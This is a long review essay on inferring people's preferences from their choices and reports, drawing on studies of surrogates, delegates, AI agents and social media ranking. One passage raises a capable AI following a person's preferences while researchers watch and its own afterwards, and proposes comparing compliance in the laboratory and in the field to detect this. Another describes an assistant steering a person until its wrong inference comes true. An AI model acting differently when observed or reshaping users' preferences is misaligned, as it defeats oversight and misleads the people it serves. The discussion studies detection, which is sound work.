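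In Suleymanov's example, the person's utilities for options A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the delegate's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and compliance is 3/4. The analyst sees only the mixture and sets A's utility to 1 for both the person and the delegate. For each other option, the frequencies then give a cubic equation whose solutions include both true utilities. For B, the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34.

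The analyst finds the false solution by working out the compliance each pair of solutions would require. For B, the pair 2 and 0.8 requires 3/4 or 1/4, the pair 2 and 1.34 requires about 0.41 or 0.59, and the last pair would require a number outside the range 0 to 1. For C, the true pair again requires 3/4 or 1/4, and the only other possible pair requires about 0.06 or 0.94. Compliance must be the same for every option, so the analyst keeps 3/4 or 1/4, the only values that work for both B and C. The same requirement shows which utilities belong together.

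The analyst can't tell which set of preferences is the person's and which is the delegate's. A delegate that follows a person who likes D best three quarters of the time makes the same choices as one that follows a person who likes A best a quarter of the time. The analyst knows exactly how far apart the two sets of preferences are, which is enough to measure misalignment. But this doesn't show what the person prefers, and a wrong guess gets her ranking exactly backwards.

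An observer could decide between the two accounts by assuming that the delegate follows the person more than half the time, but that is much of what the observer would want to check. A few choices by the person herself are better evidence. In the example, she would choose D over A five times out of six if the first account is right, but only one time in six if the second is. Two choices of D in a row would favour the first account by 25 to 1.

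This still assumes that one of the two sets of utilities is hers. In the field setting, as Suleymanov acknowledges in a footnote, the model assumes only that the AI perceives the person as following a Luce rule with those utilities, and that perception could be wrong. If Ana's assistant learned about her from lunches with colleagues who all order salad, an analyst might correctly separate the utilities the assistant ascribes to her from its own and still conclude that she loves salad. In this setting, her utilities are inferred entirely from someone else's choices, as are the ones Ana ascribes to Ben.

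Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in the field, since a capable enough AI might follow the person's preferences while researchers are watching and its own later. Suppose an assistant's compliance is 0.9 in the laboratory and is estimated at either 0.8 or 0.2 in the field. A fall to 0.8 would be small, but a fall to 0.2 would be alarming. The laboratory record of Ana's choices can show which estimate is right if her tastes and the assistant's understanding of them have not changed.

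### People who choose for others

Human delegates don't always try to follow the other person's preferences, either. Ballyk (2025) ran an experiment on risky choices that affected both the decider and a recipient. Over a third of the deciders were willing to accommodate the recipient's attitude to risk when it differed from their own. They accommodated a wide range of attitudes but tended to favour those close to their own. Other results suggest that they gave the recipient's preferences the most weight when their own were incomplete. Recipients' preferences inferred from these choices would therefore tend to look too much like the deciders'.

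Some people go further and remove options. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels asked some participants to decide which combinations of earlier and later payments other participants could choose from. These "choice architects" often removed the impatient options, even when they could have offered advice instead, and believed this was good for the choosers. They removed them even when every payment was in the future, so they can't just have been protecting people from the temptation of immediate money.

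The architects acted as if they wanted other people to live up to the architects' own ideals. They didn't tend to remove the options they wished they could resist themselves. These results point away from the explanation that the architects were acting on what the choosers would prefer after careful thought, which is the preference Harsanyi thinks should count.

The choosers still make the final choice in this experiment, so it is recorded as theirs. If an architect has removed the early payment, a chooser who takes the later one may look patient to an observer who doesn't know the original menu. An observer who does know it learns something about the architect but nothing about how the chooser ranks the two payments.

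## How often attributed preferences match people's own answers

An observer can check an attribution by asking the chooser or by seeing what she chooses next. If Ana's assistant infers that she prefers pasta to the burger, it can offer her both. Researchers have run checks like this on attributions made by strangers, relatives, AI systems and social media feeds. Some studies count later choices as the actual preference, some count answers to hypothetical questions, and others count what people say they want. Correct predictions don't establish a match, because someone with different preferences might choose or answer the same way, but frequent wrong predictions suggest that something is wrong with the attribution.

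### Strangers guessing from choices

People seem to infer preferences from choices roughly as an observer who assumes the Luce rule would. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to rank 47 cards. In one version, each card showed one or more bags of candy, and someone had taken a bag containing candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. They thought the strongest evidence was someone taking a bag with only X over a bag with four other candies. They gave much less weight to someone taking a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with only one candy, since almost anyone would take the bigger bag.

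Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer people's preferences from their choices. The model assumes that people follow the Luce rule and that a bag's utility is the sum of its candies' utilities. For example, suppose each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40% chance of 2. If the chooser takes a bag with only X over a bag with only A, the chance that X has a utility of 2 rises to 51%. If the chooser also turns down a third bag with only B, the chance rises to 56%. If every bag contains X, the chance stays at 40%.

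The correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Other students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the person choosing seemed to tolerate shock X. For these rankings, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared the evidence from two choices. A simpler model, which used only how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, had a correlation of −0.51 for candy. This model leaves out other reasons for taking a bag, such as there being no other bag to take.

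The choosers were imaginary, so the students' inferences could not be checked against real preferences. The experiment shows how people infer preferences from choices, but their conclusions about real choosers will be only as accurate as the assumptions they share with the model.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied predictions about real people. One player repeatedly chose between two ways of paying both players, with payments from 1 to 5. The other player predicted each choice and then saw it. Often, a choice fits more than one motive. Someone who takes 3 each, rather than 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player, may want the other player to do well or may just dislike being ahead. A choice between 3 each and 3 for themselves with 5 for the other player helps to separate these motives, because only wanting the other player to do well is a reason to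 take the unequal split.

Stanley and colleagues estimated the choosers' preferences from their choices, using a formula selected from 526 candidates, and treated those estimates as the choosers' actual preferences. Predictors started out correctly expecting people to care mostly about their own payoffs, which choosers weighted about nine times as heavily as the stranger's. But predictors expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the estimates showed that choosers minded being ahead more.

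Participants took turns choosing and predicting, so it is hard to explain this error by their assuming everyone else was like them. But their predictions matched the usual finding in earlier research, so some of the disagreement could come from the formula rather than the predictors.

### Relatives deciding for patients

Relatives know the person choosing far better than a stranger in a laboratory does. When a patient can't make decisions and hasn't named anyone to make them, most US states direct doctors to consult a surrogate, often a relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

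Because unconscious patients can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and ask surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. Accuracy may be lower in real decisions, since the surrogates in these studies were not grieving or under pressure.

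Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual patient's views. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. They based the rule on surveys of the American public. Where a scenario gave no numbers, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Shalowitz and colleagues think both figures are above 68% because these scenarios were easier, involving familiar situations such as comas.

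So surrogates who knew the patient seem to have predicted no better, on average, than a guess based on what most people want. But the two methods can be equally accurate and still be right about different patients. Surrogates would be worth consulting if they could identify the patients who disagree with the majority, even if they made more mistakes about everyone else.

In one set of stroke scenarios, they mostly couldn't. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives the answers of 200 patients and their surrogates about whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, rather than no treatment:

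| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 192 times out of 200, or 96%. Someone who predicted that every patient wanted the drug would have been right 195 times. Of the five patients who didn't want it, the surrogates identified one.

A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

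kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this scenario, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is therefore only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Over all four stroke scenarios, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than about 0.18. It fell to −0.02 when the question was whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial instead of taking the drug.

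Kappa is unstable when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If surrogates had identified one more of the five patients who refused the drug, kappa would have risen to about 0.35. But the raw agreement rate of 96% is more misleading, because surrogates could reach it without knowing anything about the patients.

Results also vary a lot between studies. In the studies of decisions about dementia gathered in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%. A quarter of the figures were at or below 64%, and they ranged from 33% to 100% overall.

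Shalowitz and colleagues report that talking to the patient about treatment didn't improve surrogates' accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, which suggests that these discussions make surrogates less likely to say they don't know but may not make them more accurate. Two studies in the dementia review point the other way. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher. I would give more weight to the larger review because these studies are small, but some conversations may still help.

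A computer could refine the simple rule by using the preferences of people who resemble the patient in age, religion or education. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about such algorithms, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by what was best for the patient, not by what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Better predictions would not change such a surrogate's decisions, and an observer would be wrong to treat those decisions as evidence of the patient's preferences.

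A language model can also predict what people want without knowing much about them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's own choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can match people's answers more often than another person would, without any insight into individuals. Suppose 70% of people would choose the first of two lives. A model that always picks the more popular life will match 70% of them. A person picked at random will agree with another only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, because the person picked may be in the minority. An assistant that chooses for one person also has to predict when her preference differs from the majority's.

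### AI agents that learn from choices or instructions

Ana could tell her assistant what she likes or let it learn from her orders. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two approaches using choices between lotteries. Each of 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could see their earlier choices while writing, and the agent's choices could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the standard for the comparison. Participants weren't told about this use of their choices, so they had no reason to follow their own instructions just to make the agent look good.

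The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and how well they did depended on what they knew:

| What the agent had about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two earlier choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions if they came from harder pairs. But going from the 65% baseline to 74% removes only about a quarter of the errors, and the average includes easy pairs, where one lottery was clearly better and the agent with the earlier choices was right 99% of the time. On the hard pairs it was right 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the agent with instructions. A standard economic model, which assumes expected utility with Luce-rule noise, was right 75% of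 the time overall, about as often as the agent that saw all the choices. So the agent's remaining errors probably don't come from poor use of the data.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. The gap almost disappeared when an agent used instructions that Claude wrote instead, though instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote gave only 71%. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. The words "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in people's instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

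The gap was also larger for people who violated expected utility theory more often. For instance, someone might choose $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but then choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides every chance in the first by four, so under the theory, someone who chooses the $30 option in the first pair should also choose it in the second. Ellis and Huang gave people four opportunities to show such effects. Each effect a person showed was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with choices. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well.

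The average therefore covers a lot of variation between people. The agent with choices did better for 46% of people and the agent with instructions for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Each person also had to decide which agent to use. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the one that did better for them, which is too close to half to distinguish from guessing. Since 82% of people picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, the mistakes came mostly from wrong expectations. People who picked the agent with instructions expected it to do better than the agent with choices, but on average it did worse.

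An assistant will often have both kinds of information, which can conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at cases where agents with only one kind had made different predictions. In those cases, Claude's predictions agreed with the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4's 49%. So two assistants with the same information about Ana could attribute different preferences to her.

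Written descriptions look more useful in research on recommendations. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared free-form text profiles of users' preferences with records of the items users had interacted with. Predictions from the profiles were much better when the records were short and remained competitive as the records grew. The best predictions combined the profiles, the records and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the text.

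This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lottery results. Ellis and Huang designed their 13 pairs to be informative, whereas a new user's first few clicks may reveal very little. People can also probably describe their taste in films more easily than their attitude to risk.

The kind of text a model is given also affects how well it predicts preferences. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025), language models predicted the ratings users gave items better from the users' reviews of particular items than from general descriptions of their tastes. But language models had written those descriptions by summarizing the same reviews, so the descriptions couldn't add anything the reviews left out. Descriptions written by the users themselves might have worked better.

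### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media feeds also rely on attributed preferences. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The platform treated engagement with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. If people linger on posts that annoy them, this assumption fails and the platform has the wrong choice rule.

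Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the assumption against what people said. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets accounts for whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies of emotional content often did not do.

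By this standard, the ranking barely helped. Users rated the tweets it selected 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The ranking also showed them tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the other political side.

Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement. If time spent shows what people prefer, this ranking matches their preferences better than a list of recent tweets does, but by their own answers it is hardly better overall and is worse for political tweets.

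One theoretical explanation for why usage and considered preferences differ is that platforms learn from fast, automatic reactions that people wouldn't endorse if they thought about it. Milli and colleagues cite an analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues that suggests ways for a platform to tell whether it is catering too much to these reactions and giving users too little that they value on reflection. The Twitter results fit this explanation, but they don't show which reactions were automatic. Someone might also read a hostile tweet deliberately, to find out what the other side is saying, and still not want more tweets like it.

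Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by users' own answers. From the roughly twenty tweets collected for each user, they took the ten that user had rated highest. This ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With about twenty tweets per user, there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from, so a platform with more tweets could get a different result.

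### How often people agree with themselves

When a prediction differs from someone's answer, the observer may be wrong, or the person may have given an unusual answer that day. We need to ask people the same question several times to find out how common the second case is.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as time on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The main results come from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, typically about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so people would be less likely to remember them.

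On average, people changed their answers to the repeated questions about 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs or when they took longer to answer.

These figures put a ceiling on how well anyone could predict a single answer. Suppose each person has a usual answer to a question and departs from it with probability q, independently each time. An observer who knows the usual answer can do no better than to predict it every time, which will be right with probability

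ceiling = 1 − q

Keswani and colleagues measure stability as the share of someone's answers that match their most common one. If the 6–20% is the remainder, then q is between 0.06 and 0.20, and the ceiling is 94% for the most stable question and 80% for the least stable. But "changing an answer" could also mean that two answers to the same question differ. This happens when exactly one of them departs from the usual answer, so

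probability that two answers differ = 2 × q × (1 − q)

If this is 6%, q is about 0.03 and the ceiling is 97%. If it is 20%, q is about 0.11 and the ceiling is 89%. The lower range fits the paper's definition of stability better.

Even the lower range may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same few answers to identify each person's usual answer and to measure its stability. If someone answered a question six times by tossing a coin, the more common answer would make up about 66% of the six on average, even though any prediction of the next answer would have only a 50% chance of being right.

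The maximum accuracy is lower for an observer who has seen only one earlier answer. Predicting that the person will give the same answer again is right about 89% of the time if q is 0.06, but only 68% of the time if q is 0.20. A person's past answer can therefore be a fairly poor guide to their next one, even if their usual view hasn't changed.

We can't apply these ceilings directly to the other studies. People may be more or less consistent about their own medical treatment than about strangers' kidneys. Ellis and Huang never gave anyone exactly the same pair of lotteries twice, so we can't tell from their results how much of the agents' 26% error comes from people varying their own choices. The agent that saw all 13 choices would be close to the ceiling for lotteries if that ceiling were 80%, but well below it if it were 97%.

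The calculation also assumes that a person's usual answer stays the same. If their views change, an observer who tracks the change might exceed the ceiling, while one who relies on old answers would do worse. There is some evidence of such change in the kidney study. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less.

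The researchers then divided people by how stable their answers and fitted models were. Both were relatively stable for 147 people and relatively unstable for 153. A neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When the researchers trained on one session and tested on later ones, errors for this group increased over time in three of the four comparisons.

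People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An observer should give more weight to the later answers in the first case and to the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an observer can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and suggest asking people to explain their decisions.

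## What stays unverifiable when preferences are unobserved

Researchers often test an attribution by inferring preferences from some of a person's choices and checking how well those preferences predict the rest. Suppose the assistant infers from twenty of Ana's orders that she likes salad best, then correctly predicts her next ten. If the café's menu always lists salad first, a habit of ordering the first dish would predict the same ten orders. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, so they score equally well however many orders the assistant sets aside for the test.

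Some tasks need only good predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2004 result about experts whose rewards are a weighted sum of features, such as a driver's speed and distance. A system can imitate such an expert by matching the average totals of these features, but this doesn't reveal the weights. Similarly, an assistant meant to order whatever Ana would have ordered doesn't need a model of her reasons, though it will repeat her mistakes.

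### Predictions in new circumstances

Explanations that fit equally well can come apart when circumstances change. Suppose Ana's gym accepts half of its applicants by lottery, and her reward for applying depends on the result. Here are three possibilities, leaving aside whatever membership brings later:

| What Ana might care about | Reward if she gets in | Reward if she doesn't | Average under the lottery |
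|---|---|---|---|
| Having applied | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Getting in | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Having tried without getting in | −12 | 20 | 4 |

If she goes by average rewards, she will apply equally often in all three cases while the lottery lasts, so an observer can't use her later applications during that time to tell the three explanations apart. But if the gym starts to accept everyone, applying will be worth 4, 8 or −12 to her, depending on which explanation is true.

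Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the observer's data depend on rewards only through such averages, then for any reward function, another fits the data equally well and assigns any value we choose to actions whose results differ in the new setting.

Observers can reduce this problem by testing an attribution in different settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant, but real records cover far fewer tasks. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the observer has only a sample of each person's behaviour, the test Rolland and colleagues devised for two people is not enough, and the two environments must also differ sufficiently. With one person in one environment, the paper's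 guarantee of good results covers only small changes to that environment.

All of this assumes that the observer knows how rewards turn into behaviour, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't reveal.

### Two worlds with the same record

In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), Alpay and Alpay study AI systems that read someone's personal archive, such as diaries and messages. In October 2026, they published a short proof that a longer archive may not help.

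Suppose an assistant orders food for Ana and has only a record of her past orders to go on. In one possible world, she orders salad because she loves it. In another, she orders it out of habit and would much rather have the burger. The assistant should order salad in the first world and the burger in the second, but any given record is equally likely in both. Whatever procedure it uses, its probability of ordering each dish is therefore the same in both worlds. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is ½ or less. This means that in at least one world, the assistant is wrong at least half the time. Observing more orders doesn't change this if Ana's future orders would also be the same in both worlds.

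An assistant that always orders salad is always right in the first world and always wrong in the second, while one that tosses a coin is right half the time in each. If the first world were 99 times as likely as the second, always ordering salad would have a 99% chance of being right. But the assistant can't have learned those odds from the record, because under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in both worlds doesn't change the odds.

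Convergence alone is also not evidence that the assistant's estimate is correct, which Alpay and Alpay show with an example similar to this one. Suppose the assistant moves its estimate halfway towards some target each day. The estimate will converge just as quickly if the target is wrong.

Alpay and Alpay don't conclude that nobody can learn what a person prefers. Their proof compares two possible worlds, and it no longer applies if the person reliably states a preference, if an experiment gives different results in the two worlds, or if there is a good reason to exclude one of them. In their example, someone is deciding whether to join a church, decline or postpone. Every message and every report of the person's feelings is the same in both worlds, but the worlds differ in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. Alpay and Alpay's decision rule gives an answer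 only if every admissible account of the person favours the same action. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", which they distinguish from advice to postpone, since the person may not want to postpone either. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know what Ana likes can't assume that something bland is a safe order, because she may not want that either.

Developers of AI systems often rely on choices anyway. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback back to revealed preference theory, and objects that AI researchers have mostly adopted the theory's assumptions without considering alternatives. A November 2026 working paper by Gans and Holden is titled *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* If "revealed preferences" means preferences inferred from a passive record of choices, Alpay and Alpay's proof implies that they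 are not enough without further assumptions. Under the strong assumptions of Suleymanov's model, an AI system's choices alone are usually enough to show how similar its preferences are to the person's, though not which preferences are whose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people actually face, so they are a poor guide to decisions nobody has had to make before.

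### What people say

Asking Ana what she prefers helps only if she knows and answers sincerely. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting a preference because of perceived public pressure. He argued that it can make widely disliked policies look popular, and that it helped Eastern Europe's communist governments survive because people publicly condemned dissidents they privately admired.

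Public statements can then change suddenly when hardly anything else has. Suppose ten colleagues all dislike the salad they share at lunch, but each will complain only after enough others have. Two of them need to hear one other complaint first, and the other eight each need a different number, from two to nine. Nobody complains, so an observer might think everyone likes the salad. If one of the first two becomes willing to speak up alone, the other will follow, and then so will everyone else, although nobody's taste has changed.

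People may be more honest if their answers are anonymous. Researchers can also use a list experiment, in which half of a group sees a list of harmless statements and the other half sees the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't affect their response to the others. The method also measures only the group, so an assistant couldn't use it to learn what Ana thinks.

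Sincere people may still find it hard to put their preferences into words, as Ellis and Huang's participants did, but what they write can tell an observer a lot. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had a language model predict users' choices from descriptions of items and each user's past reviews. On data from Amazon and Goodreads, collaborative filtering, which predicts choices from patterns in many users' behaviour, needed about a million recorded interactions to do as well. The researchers explain that a click shows what someone chose but not why, while a review can mention characteristics that many items share. But they too measured success by how well choices were predicted, and a reviewer who buys thrillers for the status but praises their plots would be just as predictable as one who loves the plots.

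Another approach uses tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues used such tasks to learn how a chooser plans, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using them to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In a game, researchers can set the rewards. For Ana's lunches, somebody, probably Ana, would have to supply them, so any errors in what she says would carry over into the results.

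An assistant must also keep what Ana said separate from its own conclusions about her. Alpay and Alpay tested a small language model on 32 invented cases in which the original record answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone had given permission to share information. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and sometimes added copies of a summary that contradicted the record. Even when labels showed where each item came from, the model's score fell from 45 out of 64 to 34 with one copy of the summary and to 32, the score expected from guessing, with five. Removing the summaries from the input kept the score at 45, but this was guaranteed because the model then received the same text each time. Larger models may do better, but an assistant that saves "Ana loves salad" in its notes could later treat its own guess as something she told it.

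### Changing what people know or see

An observer can often learn more by changing something than by watching. If Ana never orders the burger, she may dislike it, or she may think it sells out before noon. The assistant could tell her that burgers are available all day. Suppose she would order one the next day with probability 0.6 if she had been wrong about availability, but only 0.05 if she dislikes burgers. If she does order one, the odds that she had been wrong about availability, rather than disliking burgers, multiply by 12.

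That calculation assumes the message changes only her belief about availability. If she takes it as a recommendation, she might try a burger even though she doesn't expect to like it. If this raises the probability of such an order from 0.05 to 0.3, a burger order shifts the odds by only 2 to 1. If she doesn't believe the message, her next order may provide no evidence about why she avoided burgers before.

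Experiments that change only how options are presented can show that presentation affects choices, but not which presentation leads people to choose what they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Goldin and Reck's method for defaults doesn't solve this problem, because people can make the same mistake under every default.

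### Later approval and regret

The assistant could also wait until Ana has eaten and ask whether she is glad she chose that dish. She will know more by then, but choosing it may have changed what she likes. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that after making a choice, people often value the option they chose more and the ones they rejected less.

Suppose Ana likes curry and pasta equally, orders the curry because it comes first on the menu, and says a week later that curry is better. If the pasta had come first, she might have said that pasta was better. Her later statement therefore doesn't show that she preferred the curry when she ordered it.

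Regret can mislead too, because it may depend on luck. If Ana accepts a 1% risk of an allergic reaction and then has one, she will probably wish she had ordered something else. But taking that risk may have been the right decision given her preferences.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises the more troubling possibility that people want less because they have adapted to their situation and wrongly believe they aren't entitled to hope for more. Such people might sincerely approve of what an AI system does for them for years. On Harsanyi's account, their informed preferences could still be different, because those preferences wouldn't rest on that false belief.

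### Measuring how people decide

Response times, eye movements and brain scans can provide evidence that choices don't, but an observer needs a theory of what they measure. Suppose Ana takes ten seconds to choose salad over pasta and two seconds to choose pasta over the burger. In the model that Echenique and colleagues use, a slower choice means a weaker preference. But she may have spent the time checking the ingredients, or she may have strong reasons for wanting each dish. Watching her eyes would show whether she was reading the ingredients, but not how much she cared about them.

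The timing of the measurement also matters. Kanwal and Tran cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value. A scan taken after such a choice could therefore show an effect of choosing rather than the preference that led to the choice.

Several kinds of evidence that agree can be more convincing than a lot of one kind, because each kind depends on different assumptions. Suppose Ana says she likes salad best, chooses it even when the café shuffles the menu, and is still glad afterwards. A habit of taking the first dish would not explain her choices from the shuffled menus. But if she wants her colleagues to think she eats healthily, she might order salad and praise it whenever they are around. Then asking her once in private would be more useful than watching another hundred lunches with colleagues.

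### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Better evidence can reveal a preference only if the preference already exists. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than drawing on a stable ranking. According to Kanwal and Tran, the preference people express can depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

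Suppose Ana can choose one of two raffle tickets. One will almost certainly win her a coffee, and the other has a small chance of winning a month of lunches. She chooses the first, but when the assistant asks what she would sell each ticket for, she names a higher price for the second. Perhaps choosing makes her think about the odds, while naming a price makes her think about the prize. As with the burger and the salad at the front of the counter, she may have no preference between the tickets apart from these responses.

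*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and can't always trade one value off against another. Ana may care about both her health and enjoying her lunch without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. One alternative the paper lists is to give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. If salad is worth 4 to 7, pasta 5 to 6 and the burger 1 to 3, then salad and pasta both rank above the burger, but neither ranks above the other.

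Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than match a person's preferences. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. The standards of a good assistant provide a goal when Ana has no settled ranking. But a good assistant would still need to know what she likes for lunch, so it would face the problems of inference wherever she does have a preference.

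If people's preferences depend on their interactions with an assistant, the assistant can also make a wrong inference come true. Suppose it wrongly concludes that Ana prefers salad, and recommends salad every day until she does. It will then predict her orders correctly, and she will sincerely say that she likes salad best. A later check would find that the inferred preference matches her actual one, with no sign of the original error. Kanwal and Tran therefore want AI alignment to focus on how systems influence people's preferences over time, and whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. This approach at least draws attention to the influence, but it relies on people's endorsement, which the same system may also have influenced.

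Many preferences do seem to be stable, though. Kanwal and Tran themselves report in their review that abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent, and that people have lasting commitments to acting in line with who they think they are. Choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, about as many people had relatively stable answers as relatively unstable ones.

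I think people have settled preferences about some things but not others. New wording might lead Ana to choose curry instead of pasta, but it is unlikely to make her want a dish that she knows will make her ill. An assistant could ask her about the same two dishes in different ways and on different days, and leave them unranked if her answers keep changing. If her answers stay the same, she may have a settled preference, but the answers could also come from habit or a false belief.

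### Deciding whether to ask

An assistant has to act despite these doubts. Suppose today's special is worth either +10 or −10 to Ana, with equal odds, and skipping it is worth 0. Asking her costs 1, because it interrupts her work. Let r be the probability that her answer is right, whichever way she feels about the dish. If the assistant asks and does what she says, the expected value is

½ × r × 10 − ½ × (1 − r) × 10 − 1 = 10r − 6

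If she isn't asked, ordering and skipping are both worth 0 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if her answer is right more than 60% of the time.

The threshold is lower if Ana has to eat one of two dishes, and one is worth +10 to her and the other −10. The expected value of asking is then

r × 10 − (1 − r) × 10 − 1 = 20r − 11

and the assistant should ask if her answer is right more than 55% of the time. Asking is more valuable here because the right answer saves her from a bad lunch as well as getting her a good one.

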